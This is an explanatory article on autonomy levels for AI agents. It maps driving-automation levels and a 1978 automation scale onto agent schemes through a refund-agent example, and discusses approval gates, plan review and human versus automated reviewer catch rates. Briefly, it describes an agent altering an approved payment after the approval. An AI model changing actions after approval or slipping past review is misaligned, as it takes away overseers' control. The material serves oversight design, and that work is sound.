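# Levels of autonomy for AI agents: approval, supervision and outcome review in companies

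## The driving levels and what they classify

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Companies increasingly give each agent an autonomy level, a numbered class for how far it may go without a person's involvement. The numbering imitates the six levels of driving automation in SAE J3016, an engineering standard for cars. The driving levels have no step at which the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. That step came from an older ten-step scale, which two researchers drew up in 1978 for underwater vehicles.

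Sean Falconer, writing in VentureBeat, starts from the textbook definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. By that definition, a thermostat is an agent. For current software, Falconer narrows the term to a system that takes in information, reasons about it (usually with a large language model), acts through tools and pursues a goal. An ordinary chatbot doesn't qualify, because it answers the question and stops. This matters to companies because an agent's wrong action takes effect at once, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot usually does harm only if someone relies on it.

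Suppose a customer-service agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That makes 50 wrong decisions a day, some paying refunds the company does not owe and others refusing refunds it does. The company can have an employee review every refund before the money moves, let the agent pay and call an employee only for large or doubtful requests, or have somebody check a sample of finished decisions on Friday. If the company never considers the question, the agent will go on paying with nobody checking. The same software can run under any of these arrangements, so the agent's capability, meaning what its model, tools and access enable it to do, does not determine which one applies.

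### Six levels of driving automation

The driving levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, issued the first edition in January 2014. That edition largely adopted a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added a sixth level for full automation. SAE prepared the 2021 revision jointly with ISO, the international standards organisation.

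The levels classify only part of what people ordinarily call driving. The standard calls this part the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, and planning manoeuvres such as overtaking. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. The levels also don't count help that lasts only a moment. Automatic emergency braking, for example, does not raise a car above level 0, because the driver's role is the same before and after the system brakes. Conventional cruise control is also level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to other traffic.

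Four questions separate the levels. The first two are who steers and controls the speed in ordinary driving, and who watches the road and responds. The third is who handles the fallback, which means bringing the vehicle to a safe state, or keeping it going safely, when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions the manufacturer designed it for. The fourth is what those conditions are. Engineers call them the operational design domain, which covers road types, weather, speeds, places and times of day.

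| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who provides the fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
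| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, is the usual example of level 1. A level 2 highway feature also steers. A level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams does all of the driving until it meets something it cannot handle, such as a crash scene. It then issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. A level 4 vehicle in a city has to handle the same kind of trouble without a person taking over. If an important part fails, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help. A level 5 car can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage, so it may still stop and wait out a white-out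 snowstorm.

The operational design domain matters as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected can get onto the track. A level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower number. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of anything from level 1 to level 4 must give both the level and the domain. A refund agent's domain might be the products, sums and countries for which its developers built and tested it. Falconer considers the lack of a clear equivalent for agents that work across the open internet one of the biggest unsolved problems.

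### From watching to answering a call

The largest change in the person's role comes between level 2 and level 3. The two can look identical to a passenger because the car steers, brakes and accelerates in both cases. But a level 2 system recognises only some of the events on a road, and the driver has to notice the others without any prompt. SAE International lists practically the same duties for the driver at levels 1 and 2: do the rest of the driving, supervise the system, decide when to use it, and take over immediately when necessary. At level 3, the person may stop watching and has only to respond when the system issues a request or when something has plainly broken, such as a burst tyre.

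The standard's terms for the two states are monitoring and receptivity, and the committee explains them with the example of a telephone. Someone who hears the phone ring was receptive to it, but was not necessarily monitoring it by listening for the ring. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving, however much the car assists.

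Regulators also draw the line between levels 2 and 3. UNECE (2024), the United Nations commission under which countries agree vehicle rules, treats driver control assistance as level 2 and lets drivers disengage from driving only at levels 3 to 5. Auto Innovators (2022), an association of carmakers, complained to SAE of "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" about this difference, especially about what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

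The next step, from level 3 to level 4, arguably matters as much for safety, because it removes the person's last duty. At level 3, someone who has been free to think about other things must take over within seconds when needed. If that person does not respond, the car may take a further measure, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on, but the committee does not treat this as part of any level. It also rules that a user who has fallen asleep at level 3 is still the "fallback-ready user", because the level describes the role that the design gives a person, whether or not the person is filling it.

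### What the standard disclaims

That ruling follows from the general principle that the levels are, in SAE International's words, "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". They set no requirements, and the committee adds that nobody should conclude from a feature's level that it is unsafe. For the same reason, a level 4 classification does not show that a car drives well. That requires other evidence, such as crash records.

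Manufacturers assign the levels, and the committee holds that no complete set of tests could establish them, because a level expresses what the manufacturer intends the feature to do. A prototype designed for level 4 is therefore level 4 even while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel. A level 5 feature that encounters a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a developer's statement of level and domain as a promise to the public, which seems apt because a developer can make a promise sincerely and still fail to keep it.

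The committee calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers work as names. A higher level does not mean a better, safer or more sophisticated car, nor one that must arrive later, and a "level 2.5" cannot exist. The numbers do follow an order, however. The system first takes over steering or speed, then both, then watching the road, then the fallback, and at level 5 the limits on its domain are also removed. The committee itself lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its changes to the German scheme.

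The levels also apply to a feature in use, not to a whole vehicle. One car might offer adaptive cruise control at level 1, highway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. When the driver switches them all off, the car is at level 0. An agent with several duties can likewise have a different level for each. A company could let its refund agent answer questions about deliveries freely but require an employee's approval before it pays anyone, and a single level for the whole agent would not show this difference.

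People who assign "autonomy levels" to software agents have borrowed SAE International's classes for driving automation, but the term departs from SAE's standard. SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because some people use it for level 3 and above and others for level 5 alone, and partly because it implies self-government. Automated driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

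### The ten-step scale of 1978

The older scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers might share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later explained in the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the common belief at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics objected that it gave designers no guidance on which step to choose. Sheridan replied that the original report was never meant to provide any.

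Writing for air traffic controllers and pilots, Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, restated the scale in nine steps:

1. The human does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer suggests many ways to do the task.
3. The computer puts the possible ways in order of priority.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
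6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and ignores the human.

The ten-step version has one more step near the end, at which the computer itself decides whether to inform the human.

Companies now argue mostly about steps 5 to 7. Suppose the refund agent has prepared a $40 payment while the employee in charge is at lunch. At step 5, the customer waits because the agent can't send the money until the employee approves it. At step 6, the agent sends the money unless the employee vetoes the payment within a set time. At step 7, the agent has already sent the money and a report to the employee's inbox, but the scale doesn't require anyone to read the report.

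A single system can also operate at several levels of autonomy at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers decide separately how far to automate each. A refund agent might look up orders and assess claims without permission but wait for approval before it pays.

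### Why no driving level asks for approval

Sheridan and Verplank's steps describe how a person and a machine share a decision: who proposes an action, who may refuse it, and who is told about it afterwards. The six driving levels describe how a driver and a system divide a continuous task, and none of them has the system propose each action for the driver to approve.

SAE International doesn't explain why its levels don't include one where a person approves each action, but its account of driving provides a reason. Much of the task consists of "split-second reactions", small corrections to steering and speed that a driver makes without conscious thought. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car that had to wait two seconds for consent to each correction would travel more than 55 metres before making it. A person in the car can therefore supervise, stand ready to take over or ride as a passenger,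 but cannot approve each correction.

Approval is used in driving where there is time for it. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system initiates, and leaves the driver responsible for both. According to a commentary on the European Commission's Futurium platform, the amended regulation allows a level 2 system to begin a lane change without confirmation, provided the driver can reject or override it. This is roughly a move from step 5 to step 6 on the older scale, but both systems are level 2 on the driving scale.

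Remote assistance is the closest thing to approval in the standard. For example, a driverless level 4 car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car can wait for the answer because it has already stopped. SAE International does not give remote assistance a separate level.

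A refund, like the stationary car, can usually wait an hour without hurting anyone, so a company can require approval for each one, which a carmaker cannot do for each turn of the wheel. An approval level in an agent scale modelled on the driving levels comes from step 5 of the 1978 scale and has no counterpart in J3016. Supervision by exception, in which the agent acts without asking and a person steps in only when a limit or an alarm requires it, corresponds to level 3 in J3016. It shares level 3's difficulty that the person may not have time to drop what they are doing, understand the situation and decide. Sheridan raised this concern about air traffic controllers whom a computer alerts to a possible collision.

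## How the driving levels were rewritten for software agents

Software agents have no steering wheel and no driver inside, so anyone adapting the driving levels to them has to decide what the levels will measure. Some of the main schemes grade how much of the work an agent can do without direction, others grade the user's role, and others grade the point at which a person authorises the agent's actions. The same agent can therefore have different levels under different schemes.

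The refund agent is simple enough to use as an example for each scheme. To settle a request, it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, calculates the refund, pays it and replies to the customer.

### What the agent can do alone

An early attempt, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), set out six levels of autonomy and a separate scale for AI capability. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) At level 0 a person works without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the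 sub-tasks, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

In this account, greater capability makes the higher levels available but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. For example, even when level 5 cars are everywhere, a driving instructor may still want a level 0 car for a learner.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels more directly. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Whoever does the directing is the "principal", which for the refund agent means the company, acting through its employees. Their levels run as follows:

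- **A.0, no autonomy.** The system acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1, restricted.** It does a single task automatically, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
- **A.2, partial.** It does a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged, ready to take control at any time.
- **A.3, intermediate.** It does most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
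- **A.4, high.** It does all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it when those circumstances don't hold.
- **A.5, full.** It does all tasks without oversight or control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems. They put a Waymo driverless car at A.4, and ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 because a person has to start each task and verify the output. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools both got A.3, although AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude with tools can operate a computer. A separate scale rates what a system can change in its surroundings, and there AlphaGo scores 1 and Claude 3. The autonomy level therefore doesn't show how much damage a system could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy, A.5, undesirable unless a system's influence is wholly contained and its capabilities are both limited and robustly aligned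 with what people want.

Under these definitions, an agent's level depends on how one counts tasks. J3016 lists what belongs to the driving task, so two engineers can agree on whether a car does all of it, but no such list exists for agents in general. An agent that handles a refund independently has restricted autonomy (A.1) if the company counts the refund as one task. If the company counts the six steps separately, the same agent does most or all of its tasks independently and belongs at A.3 or A.4.

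Researchers have also defined levels for particular kinds of work. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes levels 0 to 5 for agents that manage and analyse data. The agent takes charge of the work under supervision at level 3, and the supervision ends at level 4. *Data Agents* (2026) keeps the same six levels. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only three levels for medicine (assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous) and finds that no current system fully reaches the third. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the vehicle levels to both robots and software. At Mirsky's level 3, the agent decides for itself when to return control to a person, as a surgical robot might when a wound it is suturing starts to bleed unexpectedly.

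### What the user does

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the model, tools and request the same at every level. Their example agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its task is to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

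At level 1 the user is an **operator**, who plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code, but does only what the user has requested or approved. At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can rewrite the agent's work or take it over at any time.

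At level 3 the user is a **consultant**. The agent plans and does most of the work, asking for the user's preferences and expertise as it goes. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an **approver**, and the agent displays its plan without waiting for comments. It turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can list beforehand which actions need approval. At level 5 the user is an **observer**, who can read the activity logs but whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

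The difference between levels 3 and 4 is clearest at the end of a job. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation. Feng and colleagues also placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4, based on the products as they stood in June 2025.

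The role names are easy to confuse with those in the earlier scheme, because Morris and colleagues name the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name the user's. Morris and colleagues' "consultant" is an AI at level 2 that waits for a person to call on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a person at level 3 whom the agent calls on. "Collaborator" is level 3 in Morris and colleagues' scheme and level 2 in Feng and colleagues'. OpenAI also sold an agent called Operator, which Feng and colleagues place at level 2, although in their scheme "operator" is the user's role at level 1.

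They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. By this reasoning, a company could replace the refund agent's model with a much better one without changing the agent's level of autonomy.

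To apply the scale to a company's refund agent, we have to read "user" as "the employee in charge". Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which for a refund is the customer. No company would let customers approve their own refunds, so that role has to go to an employee, even though the employee didn't make the request.

### Where permission comes in

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) deliberately kept the six-level structure of J3016. An agent's level depends mostly on what a person has to authorise. Jim Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud computing security.

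A level 0 refund agent only recommends a decision, and an employee makes the payment. At level 1 the agent can pay, but an employee must approve each payment first. At level 2 the employee approves a plan or a batch, such as all the morning's claims about one delayed shipment, and the agent works through it alone.

At level 3 nobody approves ordinary payments. People instead set boundaries, which are limits on an agent's actions that software can check. Reavis's example is an agent that may approve expenses up to $1,000 and must refer anything larger to a person. A boundary can also restrict the type of action (the agent may change files but not delete them) or its scope (test systems only). At level 4 people no longer set even narrow boundaries. They watch for anomalies and intervene when something appears wrong. A level 5 agent can set its own goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour,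 and Reavis considers it unsuitable for companies today.

This scheme is more practical than one that counts tasks because a manager can place the refund agent by looking at the payment process, without judging how capable the agent is. The scale is less consistent at the top, where level 5 brings in the agent's own aims, while levels 0 to 4 differ in what people authorise or watch. Reavis doubts that every level suits every job and asks whether any AI should have level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, which would include refunds.

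A team from ExxonMobil went further in dividing permission from ability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that analogies with the SAE levels often run the two together. Employees may be perfectly able to do a job and still need a signature before they do it. The team therefore gives each agent two numbers, one for its capability and one for its allowed autonomy. The second scale has five levels, each with an informal name:

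- **A1, hands on.** A person runs the agent for one bounded task at a time.
- **A2, instructions on.** The agent advises, and people carry out whatever they decide.
- **A3, eyes on.** The agent acts under supervision. Each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other means of limiting the harm.
- **A4, mind on.** People set goals and limits beforehand and deal with exceptions.
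- **A5, mind off.** People set policies, and the agent makes decisions within them without human intervention.

The objection applies more to some adaptations of the standard than to the standard itself. A J3016 level describes the role a design gives the driver, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define almost every level by what a system "can" do or is "able" to do. A very capable refund agent that needs an employee to approve every payment is hard to place on their scale, because its ability suggests one level and its permissions another.

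### One refund agent, five scales

The table places the refund agent on each scale under six arrangements. None of the schemes includes a rating for such an agent, so the placements are inferred from the schemes' definitions. Two numbers appear where the definitions support either.

| Arrangement | Reavis (0–5) | Feng and colleagues (1–5) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0–5) | Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy (1–5) | Morris and colleagues (0–5) |
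|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends, employee pays | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Employee approves each refund, agent pays | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 | Unclear |
| Employee approves a batch, agent pays | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 | Unclear |
| Agent pays up to a limit and asks about the rest | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Agent pays everything, employee watches for anomalies and can shut it off | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
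| Agent pays everything, manager checks a sample on Friday | No match | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 |

The problem is clearest in the second row, where an agent that needs approval for each payment is at level 1 for Reavis and level 3 for Zheng and colleagues. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels A0 to A4 and places required human approval at A2. Morris and colleagues don't mention approval in their definitions, so such an agent has no obvious place on their scale.

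The word "approver" adds to the confusion because the two schemes use it for different arrangements. Reavis puts approval at level 1, where an employee approves every action before it happens. Feng and colleagues use "approver" as the title of level 4 out of 5, where the agent tells the approver only about blockers and consequential actions, and everything else goes ahead unseen. Their scheme also allows for approval of every action, but at level 1, as one of the operator's controls.

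In the refund example, employees who approve every payment answer 10,000 requests a day. If the agent instead refers only the 2% of claims (another assumed figure) that exceed a limit or that it can't resolve, employees answer 200 requests and never see the other 9,800 claims. If wrong decisions are spread evenly, 49 of the day's 50 are among those 9,800. Theаgent "works with human approval" could describe either arrangement.

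The schemes also order agents differently. Reavis ranks an agent that acts within limits below one that people merely watch. Zheng and colleagues can reverse that order, because a closely supervised agent whose payments the company can recover fits their A3, while an agent that works alone within fixed limits is A4. Adding or subtracting one therefore can't convert levels on one scale to levels on the other.

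The last row describes outcome review, in which a person checks finished work after the actions have taken effect. None of the five scales defines a level by this practice. It falls between Reavis's level 4, which requires continuous monitoring, and level 5, where the agent sets its own goals. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scale can audit the logs, but so can people at lower levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say periodic review may be enough for A.1, which is near the bottom of their scale. An agent's level therefore gives little guidance to a company that relies on checking samples on Fridays.

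These differences can cause trouble when two organisations exchange level numbers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' internally built agents by risk, adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. Suppose a company using that method buys an agent from a supplier that follows Reavis. The supplier calls the agent level 4, meaning that people watch it for anomalies. The buyer's risk team takes level 4 to mean that the agent asks before doing anything consequential, and approves it for payments on that basis.

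### How far the driving analogy holds

Software agents have no common task equivalent to driving. Driving any vehicle involves steering, braking and watching the road, so the same six levels can cover a hatchback and a lorry. A refund agent and a coding agent share almost no actions. A company can define an equivalent for one job, as with the six steps of a refund, but another company may divide the same job differently. Both Reavis and Feng et al. largely avoid this problem by grading what people do around the agent, without specifying what the work consists of.

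The operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is meant to work, carries over better. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), an IBM engineer's conceptual model for large companies' software, replaces it with the range in which a policy is valid. For the refund agent, one policy might be valid for clothing bought in France within the past 30 days.

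Reavis's boundaries overlap with design domains, but a design domain describes where a system works properly, while a boundary limits what it may do. The refund agent might judge a $2,000 claim as accurately as a $20 one, and the company could still forbid it to pay the larger sum because a mistake would cost a hundred times as much. A $20 claim in a language nobody has tested the agent on is within the spending limit but outside the domain. Software can check the sum with one comparison, but recognising that a claim is unlike anything the developers tested, such as a new kind of fraud, is harder.

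Fallback is easier for an agent than for a car in one respect. A level 3 car that reaches its limits has to keep moving while the driver takes over, but a refund agent that meets a claim above its limit can hold the payment. Reavis's level 3 accordingly has the agent pause and request guidance. The person's role resembles that at level 3 in J3016, but the agent reaches a safe state by itself, which J3016 requires only of driving systems at levels 4 and 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.4 also departs from the standard, since the principal resumes oversight when conditions change, whereas a level 4 car handles its own fallback.

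J3016 calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition", and a car usually reaches it by stopping somewhere out of the way. An agent can safely pause only if it hasn't begun to act. If the refund agent stops after it has sent the money but before it has recorded the payment, the claim still looks open, and the next run may pay it again. Goujon replaces the car's safe stop with rollback, a return to the system's last stable state. Because rollback works only if actions can be undone, Goujon's model requires every autonomous act to be reversible. The book is explicitly conceptual and reports no test of the model.

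Many actions don't meet that requirement. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a repository, which keeps earlier versions, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. Refunds fall between the two. The company can ask for a mistaken refund back, but the customer may already have spent it. If the agent refused a valid claim, the customer may have gone to a competitor. Software therefore has no single counterpart to parking at the roadside. Feng and colleagues list as an open question what happens at their level 5 after someone presses the emergency off-switch.

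The top level also changes meaning when the driving scale is adapted for agents. The passenger in a level 5 car still chooses the destination, because J3016 leaves that choice out of the driving task. Several agent scales, however, include the choice of what to work on. Reavis's level 5 agent sets goals. In the scale by Zhu and colleagues, data agents discover problems for themselves at level 4 and invent new methods at level 5. A refund agent that paid every claim correctly, in every country and without any help, would resemble a level 5 car but would not reach level 5 on either scale, because it would still be doing the job the company gave it.

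Finally, J3016 assumes that people fill the human roles. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so a "level 4 agent" might seek its approvals from software. On the A0 to A4 scale, the top level is for agents that delegate some of their authority to subordinate agents. If the refund agent delegated its fraud checks to a second agent, the company would have to ask who supervises that agent, which the driving levels were not meant to address.

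### The case for a common scale

Proponents of agent levels accept that software differs from cars. They mainly want the levels to make discussion easier, as J3016 did for driving. Reavis calls the standard a "lingua franca" that lets regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers understand one another, and finds nothing comparable for agents. The label "AI agent" may cover both a chatbot that drafts replies for a person to check and a system that changes running software without approval. A company that can't name the difference will struggle to assess the risk, choose controls, or explain to its board or insurer what it has deployed. Reavis estimates, from conversations with practitioners and industry surveys, that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy and decide case by case.

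Zhu and colleagues argue for autonomy levels by pointing to the harm that vague terms cause with data agents. Users who misjudge an agent's limits may reject valid results or rely on wrong ones. If an agent leaks data after someone has used it beyond its abilities, it is unclear whether the operator or the vendor is responsible. Vendors can also make inflated claims that buyers have no way to compare. Zhu and colleagues credit J3016 with resolving similar confusion over the term "self-driving". *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, looks to the Automated Vehicles Act for lessons about liability for AI agents.

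Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, regulators may apply the same rules to very different agents, which would burden harmless agents and leave gaps in the rules for dangerous ones.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that even leading developers stress different properties of agents. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A level defined by the person's role could help with that mistake, but one defined by the number of tasks the agent performs probably could not, because it would leave the person's duties unstated.

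The driving levels in J3016 also seem to be much less well understood than Reavis suggests. Reavis writes that when someone mentions level 2, people commonly understand that the driver must keep watching the road. But in 2022 carmakers complained to SAE about persistent confusion, though the levels had been in use for eight years with one standards body in charge of them. Agent levels have no such body, and some of the people who proposed them make modest claims for them. Reavis offered six levels to start a conversation and wondered whether three would do. Zheng and colleagues chose five for ExxonMobil's reviews and expect that other organisations may prefer a different number. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes five and states expressly that they are not universal.

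## Approval before action

Under approval before action, the agent proposes a single action or a whole plan and acts only after a person approves it. This corresponds to step 5 of the 1978 scale and to levels 1 and 2 in Reavis's scheme. Its safety depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a human or automated reviewer stops. In three experiments published in 2026, people's catch rates ranged from about 14% to 76%. Approval looks like the safest choice for a refund agent because no money leaves the company without an employee's consent, but an employee can still approve a harmful refund.

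### How the gate works

Suppose a customer wants $40 back for a damaged lamp. The agent assesses the claim and calls the payment tool. Software between the agent and the tool holds the call and shows the proposal to an employee, next to the customer's message and the order. The employee can approve the payment, reject it or edit it, perhaps to $25 because the customer is keeping the lamp. The software then carries out the decision and logs it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

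Commercial products implement approval before action in several ways. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation and a "return of control" that lets the person change the details or add context before the action runs. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

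Approval protects the company only if the agent carries out the action the employee saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties each approval to the exact tool, recipient and contents, and requires a new check if any of these changes. If the agent recalculates the lamp refund as $400 after the employee has approved $40, the approval should lapse.

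The company also has to choose which decisions to hold for approval. A gate on the payment tool holds only payments, so the employee never sees the claims that the agent refuses. To catch wrong refusals as well, the gate has to hold all 10,000 decisions.

Rejections can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI agents for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that tools let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. An employee who rejects the $40 payment may object to the amount, or to refunding damaged lamps when the company could send a replacement. An agent told only that the payment was rejected may propose a refund of $38 when the employee wanted it to send a new lamp.

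### Approving an action or a plan

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer as a person would, separates "step confirmation" from "plan preview". It recommends step confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary work. A plan preview shows what the agent intends to do before it takes any consequential action. For example, the refund agent might propose returning the shipping fee to all 300 customers whose parcels were on one delayed lorry. The employee then makes one decision instead of 300, and can question the policy itself, which is hard to see from a single $6 payment.

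An approved plan still leaves many details open. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. The plan earned the top quality score in 717 cases, but the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of them. In about half of those failures, it chose the right action but got one of the details wrong. Agents have become much more capable since then, but a reviewer who sees only the plan still cannot catch a mistake the agent makes while carrying it out.

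People also struggled to judge the plans. He et al. suggest that clear, logical layouts made faulty plans look trustworthy, and some participants made good plans worse by editing them.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of oversight with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. Agreeing on a plan seems to help mainly by steering the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) likewise found, from interviews with 17 developers, that planning together with the agent is itself a form of oversight.

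A company can also place checkpoints partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. Each confirmation takes the user's time, but if nobody notices an error until the end, the agent must redo everything built on it. The paper's model places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

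The benefit of approval before action depends on how many later actions one mistake can affect. An AI travel agent that picks the wrong date may go on to book the wrong flight, hotel and taxi. Refund claims are mostly independent of one another, so the natural point to approve each one is just before the payment.

### Forty-two hours of review a day

If an employee takes 15 seconds over each request (an assumed figure), reviewing 10,000 requests a day takes about 42 hours. If each person reviews for six hours a day, the company needs seven people who do nothing else. Each of them handles 240 requests an hour, of which on average 1.2 are wrong.

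Measured times suggest that 15 seconds allows a quick look. In an experiment by Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026), participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, the refund reviewers would need a combined 22 hours a day. Hossain and colleagues recorded a median of 16.3 seconds with a bare approval prompt and 33.2 seconds with the screen that gave the best results. At 33.2 seconds per request, the reviewers would need 92 hours a day.

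Even 92 hours of review may be much less work than settling the claims by hand. If an employee needed five minutes to settle a claim without the agent, 10,000 claims would take 833 hours. A company could reasonably pay for 42 or 92 hours of review if the reviewers caught most of the mistakes.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running commands or modifying files. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an AI reviewer checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment that compared this reviewer with people.

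A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode would block.

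The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
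| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
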